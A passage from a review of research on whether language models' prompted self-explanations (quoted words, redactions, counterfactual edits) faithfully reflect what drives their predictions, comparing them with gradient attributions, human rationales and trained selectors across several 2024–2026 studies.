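Fayyaz and colleagues compared the words a language model picks when prompted for its rationale with words picked by attention weights and by two gradient methods. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of 100 short biographies to classify by medical occupation. To test faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed.

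The test did not work on models that could not do the task. On e-SNLI, which has three classes, the off-the-shelf open models were right 31% to 38% of the time, and some answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. Masking every word changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama-2's predictions on e-SNLI and FEVER. No choice of words can score well if the model gives the same label whatever the text contains.

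Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the open models on each classification task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3's predictions that changed in the test, before and after fine-tuning. The gradient method shown multiplies each gradient by the word's input values.

| Words masked | e-SNLI, before | e-SNLI, after | FEVER, before | FEVER, after | MedicalBios, before | MedicalBios, after |
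|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 15.3 | 22.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 36.9 | 16.1 |
| Gradient | 22.7 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 14.0 | 28.8 | 18.8 |
| Random | 18.0 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Marked by people | 24.0 | 51.0 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 40.5 | 22.3 |
| All words | 79.0 | 81.3 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 73.2 |

On FEVER before fine-tuning, masking random words changed more predictions than masking the whole text, so those scores can't be used to tell which words mattered. After fine-tuning, the better of the two gradient methods scored higher than the words the models named when prompted, for all three open models on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, masking the prompted words of Llama-3 and Mistral changed fewer predictions than masking random words. Some of this gap may come from the masking itself, because fewer words were masked when a model returned too few usable ones.

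Fine-tuning also changed how well the selected words matched those marked by humans. On e-SNLI, the F1 of the words selected by Llama-3's gradients rose from 44.6 to 49.2, while the F1 of the words it gave when prompted fell from 43.1 to 30.0, even though the model had become better at classifying. Before fine-tuning, the best agreement came from prompting GPT-4 Turbo, with an F1 of 52.5 on e-SNLI and 60.8 on MedicalBios. Fayyaz and colleagues could not compute gradients for that model, which is available only as a service.

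### A test that favored quoted words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The current version of their paper covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion weights, used without fine-tuning. The models classified the sentiment of film review sentences, looked for signs of forced labor in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against Wikipedia passages.

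Agreement with human marks depended heavily on the task. Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, 0.12 to 0.48 for the news articles and 0.12 to 0.24 for the climate claims. Length probably matters, since the film sentences average 21 tokens and the news articles 945. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the climate texts had the lowest agreement and are only about a fifth as long as the news articles. People also found the climate texts hard, and the three annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.36. Within the news articles, agreement was higher for excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" clearly indicate the label, than for abuse of a worker's vulnerability.

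For the first two tasks, Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by masking words in stages and tracking the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. Over the first 5% to 10% of the text, the gap fell fastest when they masked the words the model had quoted. Overall, these words did at least as well as the words people had marked, and better than those the gradient-based methods chose. These methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, or to publishers' names in the news articles.

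The order of masking accounts for part of this result. A quoted list has no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle used a greedy search that masked whichever quoted words lowered the gap most. For the gradient-based methods, they followed each method's own ranking. Suppose a model quotes six words and only "lovely" matters. The search masks "lovely" first, while a random order would mask it third or fourth on average. When Brandl and Eberle masked the quoted words in random order, the steep early drop disappeared.

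### Why the two studies disagree

| | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle |
|---|---|---|
| Models | fine-tuned for the main comparison | off the shelf |
| Texts | sentence pairs, claims with evidence, biographies | film review sentences, news articles |
| Predictions tested | all | correct ones only |
| Masking | as many words as people marked, all at once | in stages, quoted words sorted by effect |
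| Score | share of labels that change | fall in the probability gap |
| More faithful words | gradient methods | quoted words |

Fine-tuning may explain more than the table suggests. Llama-3 could already do the MedicalBios task before fine-tuning, and the words it quoted did better than the gradient words then but worse after fine-tuning. Brandl and Eberle tested only off-the-shelf models, and only on texts the models had classified correctly. But Mistral and Llama-2 did better with gradients on MedicalBios even before fine-tuning, so the choice of model matters too.

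Quoted words matched or beat human marks in one study and lost to them in the other. The greedy search cannot explain this difference, because Brandl and Eberle sorted both lists the same way. List length might explain it, since a search over a longer list has more chances to find an influential word, and only Fayyaz and colleagues asked for the same number of words as people had marked. Neither study therefore settles which method is more faithful in general. The advantage of quoted words over gradients is the less secure finding, because it depends on a sorting step that a user reading the quotation would not have.

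### Finding the evidence and understanding it

Elbakian and Carton asked whether a bad quotation signals a wrong label, which would help someone checking the output. They set aside whether the quoted words caused the label, accepting that prompted explanations are unfaithful in that sense. On SciFact, GPT-4's quotations had an F1 of 0.76 against human annotations when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On WikiAttack the figures were 0.85 and 0.15. The gap was much smaller on MultiRC (0.71 and 0.59) and HealthFC, a set of health claims (0.37 and 0.29).

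The two large gaps probably come partly from the data itself. Annotators marked no evidence in harmless comments, for example, so a model that wrongly labels one an attack and quotes any of it as evidence scores zero. GPT-4's wrong answers on SciFact fit this pattern, with high recall (0.75) and very low precision (0.12).

To find out why labels were wrong, Elbakian and Carton ran the same texts again with the human-marked evidence supplied in the prompt.

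- On HealthFC, 40 of GPT-4's 55 errors came with poor recall of the evidence and disappeared when the prompt supplied it. The model could interpret the evidence but had not quoted it.
- On WikiAttack, 46 of 77 errors came with good recall and remained when the prompt supplied the evidence, so the model had misinterpreted it.
- On SciFact, 30 of 50 errors came with good recall and disappeared when the prompt supplied the marked evidence along with the text. Elbakian and Carton attribute these errors to irrelevant passages that the model had also picked up.

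They then deleted the marked evidence from the texts. In 97 of the 150 HealthFC texts where GPT-4 had missed much of the evidence, it gave the right label both with the evidence deleted and with it supplied. For Evidence Inference, the same was true of 38 of 50 texts. The rest of the text often contained other sufficient evidence, so a quotation that agrees poorly with human marks is not always bad.

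### A language model against a trained selector

Liu and colleagues compared their trained selectors with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. In one test the prompt included two worked examples, and in another they fine-tuned the model on class labels. The selector in the table is FR with their attacker, the second selector that tries to flip the prediction. The table gives F1 against human-marked text, in percent. The hotel datasets have results at only one selection rate.

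| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Selector, about 10% of words | Selector, about 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 82.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 53.7 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | – |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 | – |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | – |

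The language model chose how much text to quote, so the 20% column is a poor comparison. Judging from its precision and recall, the fine-tuned version quoted about 10% of the text for appearance, 11% for aroma and 9% for palate. Compared with the selector at about 10%, it did slightly better on appearance and clearly worse on aroma and palate. The better Llama version beat the selector on hotel service and cleanliness.

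The poor results with two examples on the beer reviews seem to come partly from the model quoting text about the wrong aspect. In one published failure, the prompt asked about a beer's appearance, and the model returned praise for its balance and aftertaste, in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the quotations from responses in the wrong format. They did not report the language model's accuracy, because on two hotel datasets about half of the fine-tuned model's responses did not name a class.

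A trained selector still makes sense for someone who has thousands of labeled texts and needs the exclusion guarantee. The small language model did about as well on the hotel reviews with only two examples, but it doesn't provide that guarantee. A larger current model might well do better than either.

### Training a model to name the right words

If prompting alone gives unreliable quotations, a developer can train the model on better ones. The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answer, since the words that matter are the ones that matter to this particular model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, obtained approximate answers from the model's own behavior:

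1. The model classifies a text.
2. A program replaces one word with a redaction marker and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It does this for each word in turn.
3. The word with the largest fall becomes the target explanation.
4. The model trains on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 examples of its original instruction data so that it does not forget other skills.

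Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2, on tweet sentiment, SNLI and AG News. They also used the target words to build two other styles of explanation. In the redaction style, the model rewrites the text with the deciding word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it changes a word so that the label should flip. They counted an explanation as faithful if the label changed when the model classified the edited text in a new session.

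The table gives the share of faithful explanations for the larger model, before and after training.

| Style | Tweets | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, the share rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct class labels instead usually brought little or no gain, which fits the results of Fayyaz and colleagues. The scores for naming a word are low partly because few predictions depend on a single word. Even the target words changed the label in only about 30% of the sampled tweets.

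After the larger model was trained to name the deciding word in tweets, it also became better at redacting and rewriting tweets, though it was not trained to do either. It improved at naming words in SNLI (by 0.072) and AG News (by 0.044). When the prompt allowed any number of words, its faithful share for tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435. Training on redacting or rewriting, however, carried over poorly to new tasks.

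These gains may overstate what the model learned. The training targets and the test for naming words both rely on replacing words with the same marker, so the model practiced almost exactly what the test measures. After training to name words, the larger model's accuracy also fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on AG News, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss. A less reliable classifier may change its label more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score.

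Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained models to describe how input tokens influence their outputs, using tens of thousands of examples. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks, at least after training.

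### Newer models and larger ones

Larger models might need less training of this kind. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion weights. Each model classified film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs, then made a small edit meant to change its own label. The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits within the text that people had marked as evidence.

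Telling the models to name the key words before editing made their edits smaller and increased the overlap with the words people had marked, but the edits changed the label less often. Asking for key words can therefore make an explanation more convincing but less faithful. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that such edits can be highly faithful but need to be checked individually, which only takes running the model again on the edited text.

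*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behavior. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 on math and knowledge questions, not on classification. They deleted one earlier word at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether its most probable next word changed. They then asked the same model whether deleting that word would change the next one. For words whose deletion did change it, the Qwen models wrongly answered "no" 31% to 80% of the time and the Gemma models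 11% to 46%. Larger models were often no better.

In one example, deleting "and" changed the most probable next word from "complete" to "significant". Their original probabilities were close, 14.4% and 12.1%, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. Human annotators judged 87% of a sample of 150 such words superfluous to the reasoning. A model asked which words decided its prediction would probably leave them out, which would make its answer look sensible.

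Even an accurate list of words may not help a reader much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of a model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the model's answer to another. Explanations giving the most influential sentence, found by altering the text, raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Those giving the most influential words changed it by about one point at most, and lowered it for two of the three models.
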